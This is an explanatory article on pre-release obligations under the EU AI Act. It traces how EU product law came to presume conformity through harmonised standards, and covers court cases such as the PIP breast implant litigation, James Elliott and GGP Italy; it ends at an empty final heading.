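# Pre-deployment approval and presumptions of conformity under the EU AI Act

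## What the AI Act requires before release, and who the actors are

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and it obliges companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Most other AI systems face no requirements. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an estimate from the time of the original proposal that put their share at 85%. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in a separate chapter.

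Much of the Act works ex ante, through legal checks that a company must complete before anyone sells or uses its product, but it is not a licensing system. Most providers of high-risk systems (roughly, the companies that develop the systems and market them under their own names) assess their own products. The Act lists eight sensitive areas of use, and in seven of them the procedure involves no outside assessor. These are legal categories, so the share of actual products that need no outside assessor could be different. The provider of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and manage the model's risks, but it does not need approval to release the model.

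### Four forms of control before sale

Authorisation is the strictest form of ex ante control. A company may not sell its product until a public authority has examined it and given permission. A drug company, for example, submits its trial data and cannot market the drug in the EU until the Commission or a national agency grants a marketing authorisation. The AI Act requires no such permit for ordinary sales, and the authorisation it does contain lets a provider reach the market sooner. Under *Article 46*, reproduced on the website RGPD, a national authority may allow a specific high-risk system onto its country's market before the provider has finished the normal assessment. The provider must justify the request with exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues.

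In certification, an independent assessor does the examination. For example, an outside testing organisation has to examine and certify the design of a new model of gas boiler before the manufacturer can sell it. The AI Act uses certification for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for AI in products that already need an outside assessor, such as many medical devices. For the biometric systems, the assessor examines the provider's quality management system (its internal procedures for design, development and testing) and the AI system's technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. In a variant close to a state check, a public authority replaces the independent assessor if police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the biometric system.

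Under the AI Act's "internal control" procedure, the provider assesses its own system, and nobody outside the company has to examine it before sale. The maker of an electric kettle follows a similar process when it tests the kettle, keeps a technical file, signs a declaration that the kettle meets EU law and puts the CE marking on it. Under the European Commission's *Article 43* text, internal control is compulsory for seven of the eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Providers of biometric systems may also choose it if they have applied the relevant European standards in full. After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database, according to the European Commission's guidance for companies. The Commission can move any of the seven areas to outside assessment without a new act of Parliament,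 after weighing how well internal control works and whether there are enough assessors.

Notification is the least demanding requirement for a company. A cosmetics firm, for example, enters a new shampoo in an EU-wide portal before sale, and no official has to approve the entry. The AI Act uses notification for the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 52* text gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the legal criterion for "systemic risk" or the provider learns that it will. The deadline therefore depends on the model's development, not its release date. A provider may argue that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission's decision determines which duties apply but not whether the model may go on sale.

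The Commission has strong powers over models, even though a provider can lawfully release one without applying for a permit. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require measures against risks and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission, it can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can use all of these powers without a prior application from the provider.

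### AI systems and AI models

An AI system is something a person or organisation can use, and an AI model is a component of it. A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples.

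As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that it therefore poses systemic risk. The provider can contest that presumption.

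The AI Act sets separate duties for AI systems and general-purpose models, and these often fall on different companies. Suppose a software firm builds a tool that ranks job applicants and runs it on another company's language model. The firm must assess the tool as a high-risk system. The company behind the model has duties for the model, and must also agree in writing with the firm on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, have no category of their own. According to the European Commission, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so both sets of rules can apply.

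A system's capability does not determine whether it is high-risk. A simple program for filtering CVs can be high-risk, while a much more capable general-purpose chatbot may not be.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

The product route starts from existing safety law. Annex I of the Act lists 20 EU product laws, according to the *High-risk AI systems* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. They cover products such as toys, medical devices and radio equipment. Under the European Commission's *Article 6* text, a system must be a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of such a product, and that law must also require an outside assessment of the product. An AI application in robot-assisted surgery is a typical case.

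*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the first amendment of the AI Act, narrowed this route. Known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, it has been in force since 27 July 2026. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. AI also no longer becomes high-risk by this route if the product needs an outside assessment only for reasons such as radio interference. The amendment clarified that high-risk AI on this route does not always need an outside assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip that assessment if it follows European standards, and the manufacturer keeps this option when it adds high-risk AI, provided it also follows standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements.

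For products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and medical devices, the AI Act's requirements apply directly and form part of the normal product assessment. For products in Section B, which includes aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery, very little of the Act applies directly. Instead, the Commission and lawmakers are to write matching requirements into each sector's laws.

The other route depends on what the system is used for. Annex III lists eight areas, which INNOQ's *Annex III* summary gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The system must match a specific use listed under one of these areas. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples.

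Article 6 exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm because, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves the result of work that a person has already completed. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies, and therefore whether the system needs a conformity assessment. If it claims the exemption, it must document its reasons before release, register the system and give authorities the documentation on request. The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidance with worked examples. Its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* went out for public consultation, with comments open until 23 July 2026.

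### What counts as release

The Act's checks come before a system or model is placed on the market, or a system is put into service. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A free download or an open-source release can count, because payment is irrelevant. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use directly to the organisation that will use it, or starting to use it oneself. A bank that writes its own credit-scoring software and never sells it places nothing on the market, but it has to complete the same assessment as a software company would because it puts a system into service. Real-world testing counts as neither event if the tester keeps to the Act's conditions.

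Only systems can be "put into service" under the Act, so the only relevant event for a model is being placed on the market. The European Commission considers a model that a company trains and uses internally to have been placed on the market at least where it is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or where its use affects the rights of people there. The Act does not cover models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

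### Who does what

The European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance lists software that finds public figures in broadcasters' archive footage by face and voice as an example of high-risk remote biometric identification. A firm that supplies this software to broadcasters is the provider, whether it sells the software or gives it away, and even if it paid a contractor to write it. The broadcaster is the deployer, meaning an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use.

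If the firm cannot or does not rely on internal control, it applies to any notified body it chooses. Notified bodies are independent organisations that test, inspect and certify. They are called "notified" because a member state assesses and designates each one, then notifies the Commission and the other member states. The national office in charge of this process is the notifying authority, which supervises notified bodies and does not examine AI systems.

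The market surveillance authority, also national, works mostly after release. It checks systems already on sale and can order a provider to fix them, withdraw them from the supply chain or recall them from deployers. It can also grant the exceptional permits under Article 46.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models at EU level. References to the AI Office in the Act legally mean the Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the office has also supervised some AI systems, chiefly those whose provider also made the underlying model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

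CEN and CENELEC, the European Committee for Standardisation and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation, are associations of national standards organisations, not authorities. They write technical standards at the Commission's request. When the Commission cites such a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. This means that authorities take the system to meet the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The European Parliament reports that, as of October 2026, the two organisations had published only one of the standards the Commission requested for high-risk AI. If the high-risk rules applied today, the archive-software firm would not have a full set of standards to follow and would almost certainly need a notified body.

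### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council postponed both start dates for these rules because standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

| Date | What begins to apply | Date before the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement of those duties | Same |
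| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems tied to Annex I products | 2 August 2027 |

Products that reach the market early get easier treatment. Models that were available before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption covers the whole type of system, including copies sold later. For example, a company that lawfully sells one copy of its recruitment software to a private employer in November 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards without any assessment under the Act.

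## 1985 to 2012: how EU product law came to presume conformity

The AI Act's method of control comes from EU law on ordinary goods such as toys, lifts and machines. That law developed because member states of the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, had different safety rules in the 1960s and 1970s. A manufacturer might have to build and test a different version of a tractor for each country. The European Court of Justice eased this problem in 1979 in *Cassis de Dijon*, a case about a French blackcurrant liqueur, when it held that goods lawfully sold in one member state should normally be free to enter the others. But a country could still keep a product out to protect health or safety, so manufacturers needed common European rules where national safety rules differed.

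Article 100 of the Community's founding treaty required member states' ministers to agree unanimously on common rules, and the directives they negotiated often fixed a product's dimensions, materials and test methods. Tractors, for example, had one directive for rear-view mirrors and another for the driver's seat. Negotiations could last for years, and engineers might have moved on to newer designs by the time a directive took effect.

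### The bargain of 1985

The Council (1985), which brings together ministers from the member states, approved a "new approach" in a resolution of 7 May 1985. The resolution recorded the Commission's wish to "halt the proliferation of excessively technical separate Directives for each product". From then on, legislators would set only the "essential requirements", the level of safety that a broad class of products must achieve, and European standards organisations would write the technical detail. These standards were voluntary, but national authorities had to presume that a product built to them met the essential requirements. A manufacturer that did not follow the standards had to prove that its product met the requirements.

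According to SESEC's *Standards & Legislation in Europe*, essential requirements should preferably concern performance or function. For example, the law may require that a toy for small children have no parts they could swallow, and leave the measurements and tests to a standard. The Council wanted the requirements to be precise enough to bind manufacturers legally and to let a certification body judge a product even where no standard existed. A standard was therefore meant to be a convenient but optional way to comply.

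The resolution also barred member states from setting up their own systems of checks before sale unless a directive for a specific sector required them. Member states would instead rely on spot checks of goods already on the market. An authority could still ban a product it found dangerous, even one that followed a standard and had a certificate. It then had to tell the Commission whether the product failed the essential requirements, the manufacturer had applied a standard incorrectly, or the standard itself was defective. If the Commission found the ban justified, the other member states had to block the product too.

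The 1985 plan was stricter in one respect than some current product laws, because it required a manufacturer that departed from the standards to obtain an attestation from an independent body. The toy law keeps this requirement, but the law on low-voltage electrical equipment lets a manufacturer assess its own design whether or not the design follows a standard. The AI Act keeps the requirement for only one of its eight sensitive areas, biometrics.

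The first New Approach directives covered simple pressure vessels (1987) and toys (1988). The New Approach made lawmaking easier, but so did the Single European Act, a treaty reform that in July 1987 replaced unanimity with majority voting for most internal market laws.

### How a standard acquires legal effect

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* sets out the current procedure. The Commission requests a standard, specifying what it must cover and a deadline. Before issuing the request, the Commission consults the standards organisations and interested groups, and a committee of member states votes on the draft. The request then goes to one or more of CEN, CENELEC and ETSI (the European Telecommunications Standards Institute), which have a month to accept or refuse it.

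At CEN and CENELEC, a technical committee drafts each standard. National standards bodies send the experts, many of whom work for manufacturers. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, usually lasting 12 weeks, in which each national body collects comments from its country. After the committee has dealt with the comments, the national bodies vote on the final text, and larger countries' votes count for more. If they approve it, every national body must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any of its standards that conflict with it.

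At this stage the new standard has no special legal effect. The Commission must first assess whether it matches the request and satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover. If it does, the Commission publishes the standard's number and title in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins with this citation. A standard can therefore be on sale for months, or permanently, without giving manufacturers a presumption.

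A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard before or after it is cited. The objection must explain in detail why the standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. Companies and campaign groups cannot object themselves, so they have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so. The Commission consults experts and then decides whether to cite the standard, refuse to cite it or withdraw an existing citation. It publishes these decisions on its *Notification system* web page.

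The Commission can also cite a standard with a restriction. In January 2015, after a formal objection, it cited a standard for earth-moving machinery but excluded the clause on how well the operator can see around the machine. A manufacturer that followed the whole standard gained a presumption of conformity with the other requirements the standard covered, but had to show by other means that the operator's view was adequate.

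Most citations end more routinely, when a revised standard replaces the old one. The Commission usually sets a date for withdrawing the old reference, so that manufacturers have time to adapt. Products that still follow the old version after that date lose the presumption. They do not automatically become illegal, because the essential requirements may not have changed, but the manufacturer needs other evidence that the products meet those requirements.

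Developing a standard takes six years on average, according to the Commission. In a 2025 evaluation, the Commission attributed the slow pace to procedural hurdles, repeated quality problems in drafts, poor coordination, the growing number of laws that need standards, and extra checks it had introduced after court rulings. The New Approach relieved the legislature of setting technical detail so that rules could keep up with technology, but much of the delay has moved to the standards organisations and the Commission's review of their work.

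### Annex ZA and the limits of a presumption

A standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the legal requirements it covers. A European standard written for a product law normally identifies these requirements in an annex, called Annex ZA in CEN standards and usually Annex ZZ in CENELEC standards. A table in the annex matches the law's essential requirements with the clauses of the standard that address them. Drafters can use a remarks column to note that a clause covers a requirement only in part.

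Following a standard gives no presumption of conformity with requirements missing from its table. The standard on the mechanical properties of toys, for instance, deals with sharp edges and small parts but gives no presumption about toxic metals in the paint, which a separate standard covers. The presumption is also limited to products within the standard's scope, so a standard for domestic products gives no presumption for an industrial version, even if both must meet the same legal requirement. A product can therefore comply with European standards but be presumed to meet only some of its legal requirements.

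This table is the standards organisation's own claim about the law. The Commission checks the claim before citing the standard and can override it with a restriction, as it did for earth-moving machinery.

### Assessment modules and the CE marking

A presumption determines what counts as good evidence of safety, but a product law must also specify who examines that evidence. In 1990 the Council adopted a common set of procedures for this, known as modules. Parliament and the Council updated them in Decision No 768/2008/EC, a template for future product laws. That decision and the 2008 rules on accreditation (official checks of assessors' competence) and market surveillance form the core of the New Legislative Framework, which modernised the New Approach.

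The decision has eight basic modules, some with variants:

| Module | What an outside body examines |
|---|---|
| A: internal production control | Nothing in the basic version; variants add product tests or random checks |
| B: type examination | The design, usually with a specimen of the product |
| C: conformity to type, with internal production control | Nothing in the basic version; variants add product tests or random checks |
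| D: production quality assurance | The manufacturer's quality system for production, inspection and testing |
| E: product quality assurance | The manufacturer's quality system for final inspection and testing |
| F: product verification | Every finished product, or a statistical sample |
| G: unit verification | One individual product, such as a custom-built machine |
| H: full quality assurance | The manufacturer's quality system for design, production and testing; a variant adds examination of the design |

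Module B covers only the design stage, so legislators pair it with a module for the production stage, such as C, D, E or F. Modules A, G and H cover both stages. Each product law states which modules manufacturers may use for which products, and legislators are supposed to weigh the risks and the burden on companies when choosing them. The AI Act's internal control is related to module A, and its outside assessment for biometric systems resembles the variant of module H that adds an examination of the design.

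The manufacturer affixes the CE marking at the end of the procedure and so takes responsibility for ensuring that the product conforms with every EU law that requires it to carry the marking. Authorities must then let the product circulate throughout the EU unless they have grounds to act against it. The same system applies in the wider European Economic Area, according to CEN's *The 'New Approach'*.

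The CE marking does not mean that an official or independent expert has approved the product. It also does not show that the manufacturer used European standards, made the product in Europe or exceeded the legal minimum. A four-digit number beside the letters identifies a notified body that took part in the production stage. If a notified body examined only the design, no number appears, so a shopper cannot tell the product from one that the manufacturer assessed alone.

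### A toy with and without a standard

Suppose a company makes a wooden duck on wheels for two-year-olds. Under the 2009 Toy Safety Directive, which a new regulation will replace in 2030, no part of the duck may be small enough for a child to swallow or inhale. The measurements are in the cited standard, EN 71-1, rather than in the directive. A tester drops the duck, twists and pulls its wheels with a set force, and puts anything that comes off into a metal cylinder about 32 millimetres wide. The duck fails if any loose part fits entirely inside the cylinder.

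If the company applies cited standards covering all the safety requirements relevant to the duck, it can use module A. It analyses the duck's hazards and either tests the duck itself or pays a laboratory to test it, without needing a notified body. If an inspector later questions the wheels, the company can present its test results under EN 71-1. The inspector must then find that the company misapplied the standard, that production ducks differ from the tested one, or that the standard fails to address a danger. The presumption moves the burden of proof to the authority, at least for the requirements that the standards cover.

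Now suppose the company attaches the wheels with a new flexible joint and tests it by its own method, because it thinks the standard's pull test is unsuitable. This is lawful, but the company loses the presumption for the requirement about small parts and can no longer use module A. It must send a specimen and its technical documentation to a notified body for type examination (module B). The assessor judges the design directly against the directive's requirement, and the company has to convince the assessor that its method shows the duck is safe. Once it has a certificate, the company must still ensure that every duck it produces matches the approved specimen (module C).

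The company must take the same route if no suitable standard exists or if the Commission has cited a relevant standard with a restriction. So although standards are voluntary, a small toymaker has a strong financial reason to follow them. The experts who write a toy standard cannot legislate, but in practice they decide how most toymakers build and test their products.

Whichever route the company takes, an authority can order the duck off the market if it turns out to be dangerous, even if the company applied every standard correctly. The presumption is only evidence that the duck complies and does not give the company permission to sell it.

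### Products that still need permission

The EU never applied this system to all products. The 1985 resolution confined the New Approach to areas where it was feasible and allowed for prior control in special sectors. The European Commission's *Completing the Internal Market* (1989) listed motor vehicles and pharmaceuticals under separate headings from the New Approach. Medicines, aircraft and road vehicles still need a public authority's approval.

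For many new medicines, the European Medicines Agency assesses the company's evidence and the Commission grants the authorisation. The EU Aviation Safety Agency certifies each new aircraft design, and a national authority then issues a certificate of airworthiness for each aircraft. A new car model needs type-approval from the authority of one member state, and that approval is then valid throughout the EU.

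Under these regimes, a product stays off the market for as long as the authority takes to decide. Under the New Approach, a manufacturer can start selling as soon as it has completed its procedure, and the authority has to act if it wants to stop the sale.

Lifts, chainsaws and gas boilers can kill people too, yet they all carry the CE marking, so danger alone cannot explain why the EU treats these products differently. With medicines, a tablet's composition does not show whether it does more good than harm. That takes clinical trials and a judgement about which side effects are acceptable for which illness, and nobody can write that judgement into a standard in advance. Europe's first common law on medicines, in 1965, followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative sold to pregnant women caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

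A single design flaw in an airliner can kill hundreds of people. New airliner designs are few enough for an agency to examine each one closely, and international aviation treaties in any case require states to certify airworthiness. The explanation for cars is more historical. By 1970 the Community had built a type-approval system with detailed limits in the law itself, and it kept that system when it adopted the New Approach.

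A system can require authorisation and still use presumptions. The EU Aviation Safety Agency publishes "acceptable means of compliance", which are voluntary ways of meeting the aviation rules. A company that follows them can show more easily that it complies, but it still needs a certificate. A permit also does not guarantee a safe product. Volkswagen obtained type-approval for diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. The approval authorities examined the cars before sale and did not discover this.

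### Proposals to change the system

The Commission is now revising both the standardisation regulation and the New Legislative Framework. According to a June 2026 briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), the Commission had grouped these two reviews with a review of market surveillance under the name "European product act". It planned to propose all three laws in the third quarter of 2026.

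The Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation in October. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, writes that the legal status of harmonised standards under the 2012 rules was uncertain and that the rules had adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests. It would also let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised, and guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law. The Commission expects the average development time to fall from six years to four.

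The proposal would keep harmonised standards but let manufacturers use more kinds of documents as evidence of conformity. It would allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under certain conditions. Manufacturers could also support a claim of conformity with "interim deliverables", which a standards organisation issues before the full standard is ready. The effect on the presumption depends on how much legal weight these documents carry. If an interim deliverable gave the same presumption as a cited standard, manufacturers could rely on it years earlier, possibly before a full public enquiry and vote.

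The Commission also wants to clarify when it may use common specifications, the technical rules it can adopt itself when suitable standards are missing. Where a product law provides for them, products that follow them are presumed to conform, just as if they followed a cited standard. The AI Act already has this fallback. In May 2025 the Commission proposed amendments on digitalisation and common specifications to 20 other product laws (European Commission, 2025). Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warned in *Common Specifications* that adopting such specifications ahead of the wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

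Standards organisations have an interest in keeping the fallback narrow. In *European Product Act*, CEN and CENELEC ask the EU to recognise harmonised standards as the preferred tool for technical detail and to keep the procedure for citing them stable and transparent. Small firms are more concerned about who writes the standards. On 3 December 2026, three business groups welcomed the aims of the proposed regulation in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, but called for stronger representation of small companies. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so the 2012 regulation continues to govern how a standard gains and loses its presumption of conformity.

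## 2010 to 2024: what a scandal and the courts showed about presumptions and reviewers

### The PIP breast implants

In March 2010, inspectors from the French health products agency visited Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world. They found that PIP had filled many of its implants with a much cheaper industrial silicone instead of the Nusil medical silicone named in the file behind its CE marking. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) reports that about 300,000 women were affected.

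PIP could not certify these implants itself, so it hired TÜV Rheinland, a private German testing company, as its notified body. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), set out the certification history in a judgment. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in October 2002, March 2004 and December 2007. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design and issued certificates for it in March 2004 and May 2009. Criminal investigators later dated the start of the fraud to October 2002, the month of the first renewal.

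Verbruggen and van Leeuwen describe in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* how PIP avoided detection. It kept its purchases of industrial gel out of its business records and falsified invoices for the approved gel. TÜV carried out eight assessments at the factory between 1998 and 2008, announced every one in advance and never physically inspected an implant. PIP used the two gels at random, so a woman could find out which one she had only by having the implant removed. The French health ministry advised removal as a precaution, because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

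TÜV's certificates covered PIP's procedures and its design on paper. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland argues that its legal role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen argue that certification is not meant to detect fraud and depends largely on firms being willing to follow the rules. The AI Act's outside assessment of biometric systems could have the same weakness, because it also centres on a quality system and technical documentation.

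The EU responded with a stricter law on medical devices, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced inspection at least once every five years and take samples to compare with the approved design. To catch the kind of fraud PIP committed, they must also check that the manufacturer has bought enough raw material for the number of products it has made. The regulation also tightened the rules on assessors' independence and qualifications, and requires member states to supervise them more closely.

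### What a notified body owes to patients

PIP went into liquidation within two weeks of the inspection, so its victims looked for someone else to sue. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that if TÜV had checked the delivery notes and invoices, it would have found that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical devices directive then in force had required of TÜV.

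In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations, including establishing whether the manufacturer could keep its certificate.

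This standard is hard to apply to a concealed fraud, because an assessor that does not have to look for evidence may never find any that would oblige it to act. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen doubt that a body making only announced visits would uncover such a fraud, and ask how TÜV could have learned of PIP's except from public sources.

The Court also held that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect patients, but that this did not give patients a right to compensation under EU law, because the directive did not create one. The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance without specifying whose claims it had to cover. National law therefore determines when a notified body must pay compensation. It may not treat these claims less favourably than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible to win. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen find it "somewhat artificial"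 to separate a duty to protect patients from the patients' right to sue over a breach of it.

Schmitt lost in June 2017. The German court ruled that, on the facts she had put forward, it could not find that TÜV knew or should have known of the problem before she received her implants.

### The French claims against TÜV

French courts applying the same directive disagreed for a decade. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to 1,599 women and six distributors, and awarded interim damages of about €3,000 each. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015. The Cour de cassation quashed the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris (summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021).

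Meanwhile, more than 20,000 women had joined a second action in Toulon, which TÜV also lost. This time the Aix court found against TÜV on appeal, in February 2021, and was the first appeal court to do so, according to a notice from the French Cours d'appel (2021). The Paris court followed in May, although it rejected many of the claims. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*, TÜV's lawyer objected that the Paris decision contradicted both *Schmitt* and a January 2021 ruling by the Versailles appeal court.

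The crucial evidence in France was PIP's own purchasing record. The criminal investigation had shown that PIP's purchases of Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that year. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department during their visits. TÜV replied that comparing gel purchases with production was complicated, since PIP bought many materials, made other products and held stocks, and that nobody would attempt the comparison without already suspecting something. It added that PIP's implants had ruptured at about the average rate for the industry between 2002 and 2007.

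In May 2023 the Cour de cassation held that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. It found that the warning signs were already in accounts the auditors admitted they had checked. It did not require routine surprise inspections, which would have conflicted with *Schmitt*. The German and French courts applied the same rule but reached opposite results, largely because they had different evidence about what TÜV could have noticed.

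The Cour de cassation still quashed part of the Aix judgment, because the Aix court had held TÜV responsible for CE markings going back to April 2001. The fraud began in late 2002, and the auditors should have spotted the mismatch in November 2004. In a parallel case, the Cour de cassation (2023) found that an appeal court had set the start of TÜV's duty to make surprise visits too late, in September 2006.

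Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that the rulings had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. TÜV called them "another step" in the dispute and pointed out that the criminal courts had recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud. TÜV could be both liable and a victim, since PIP could deceive an assessor that was also careless. The cases then went to the appeal court in Lyon, whose judgments would be open to a further appeal.

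### Fra.bo: a private certifier as gatekeeper

The PIP litigation concerned an assessor that let a bad product through. Fra.bo, an Italian maker of copper pipe fittings, complained that an assessor had kept a good one out. The assessor, DVGW, was a private non-profit association that wrote technical standards for Germany's gas and water industry and certified products against them. It refused to accept the test results that Fra.bo relied on to sell its fittings lawfully in Italy.

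EU law forbids member states to obstruct imports from one another, but DVGW was not a state. It also had no formal monopoly, because a manufacturer could try to prove by other means that its fittings were suitable. But this was difficult and expensive, and virtually all German customers bought DVGW-certified fittings anyway, according to European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012). The Court of Justice concluded that DVGW "in reality holds the power to regulate the entry into the German market", so the free movement rules applied to it.

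A court in Düsseldorf then ruled in 2013 that DVGW should have recognised the Italian test results. The case involved a national certification scheme, not a standard cited in the Official Journal. But it established that a private body can be bound by rules written for states if national law gives weight to its certificates and manufacturers have no realistic alternative to them.

### James Elliott: cracked floors in Dublin

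The judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016) concerned a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. The builder, James Elliott, laid the floors on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. Cracks spread through the floors and ceilings until nobody could use the building, and the builder paid €1.5 million for repairs. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make it swell when damp.

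The builder sued under Irish sales law, which requires goods to be of "merchantable quality", roughly meaning as fit for their usual purposes as a buyer can reasonably expect. A harmonised standard also limited the stone's sulphur content and specified how to measure it. Tests on stone taken from the building showed that it did not meet the standard. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether only the standard's own tests, done when the stone was supplied, could prove a breach, and whether a court had to presume that stone produced to the standard was of good quality.

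The Court first held that it could interpret a harmonised standard written by a private organisation, because a standard cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law". The Commission had requested the standard, monitored its drafting and published its reference, and that publication gave the standard its legal effects. The Court accepted that manufacturers could prove compliance in other ways, but held that this did not remove those effects.

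The Court of Justice then limited the standard's role in the dispute. The directive on construction products aimed to remove barriers to trade, so the presumption only let products circulate freely in the EU. An Irish court deciding a contract claim did not have to presume that the stone was good, and could rely on other tests carried out later. Keating Chambers' *James Elliott Construction Ltd v Irish Asphalt* reports that the Irish Supreme Court found a breach of the term on merchantable quality but not of the separate term on fitness for purpose.

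Cuccuru argues in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards* that the judgment opens the way for the EU courts to become more closely involved in standardisation. National courts can now ask the Court of Justice to interpret a harmonised standard, even though the Court neither wrote nor adopted it.

### Global Garden Products: a lawnmower between two standards

Three months later, the EU's lower court ruled on how the presumption applies when an authority wants a product off the market. Global Garden Products, an Italian company, made an electric lawnmower that followed the 2006 version of a harmonised standard, which set no exact minimum distance between the blade and the rear wall of its housing. A stricter 2010 version required at least 120 millimetres. A laboratory tested one of the mowers for the Latvian authorities and measured a distance of 87 millimetres.

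The Latvian authorities concluded that the mower was unsafe. The company withdrew the mower but argued that it had been lawful, because the old standard still gave a presumption of conformity until 1 September 2013, when production ended. The Commission agreed with Latvia in 2015, and Swedish authorities then announced that nobody could sell or use the mower.

In *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017), the General Court of the European Union annulled the Commission's decision. The Commission had argued that the 2006 standard lost its effect in 2009, when a new machinery directive replaced the one under which the standard had been cited. The judges rejected this argument because the Commission had never announced the loss of effect in the Official Journal. They calculated that the Commission's reading would have left manufacturers with about 200 fewer usable standards at once, and makers of electric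 lawnmowers with none for about 15 months.

The court added that the presumption would not have stopped Latvia from acting against a dangerous mower, but the authorities had to prove that the mower failed the directive's own safety requirements. They had shown only that it failed a newer standard, which the manufacturer did not yet have to follow. The court also confirmed that a citation in the Official Journal is a legal act that can be challenged in the EU courts.

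### Public.Resource.Org: who may read the standards

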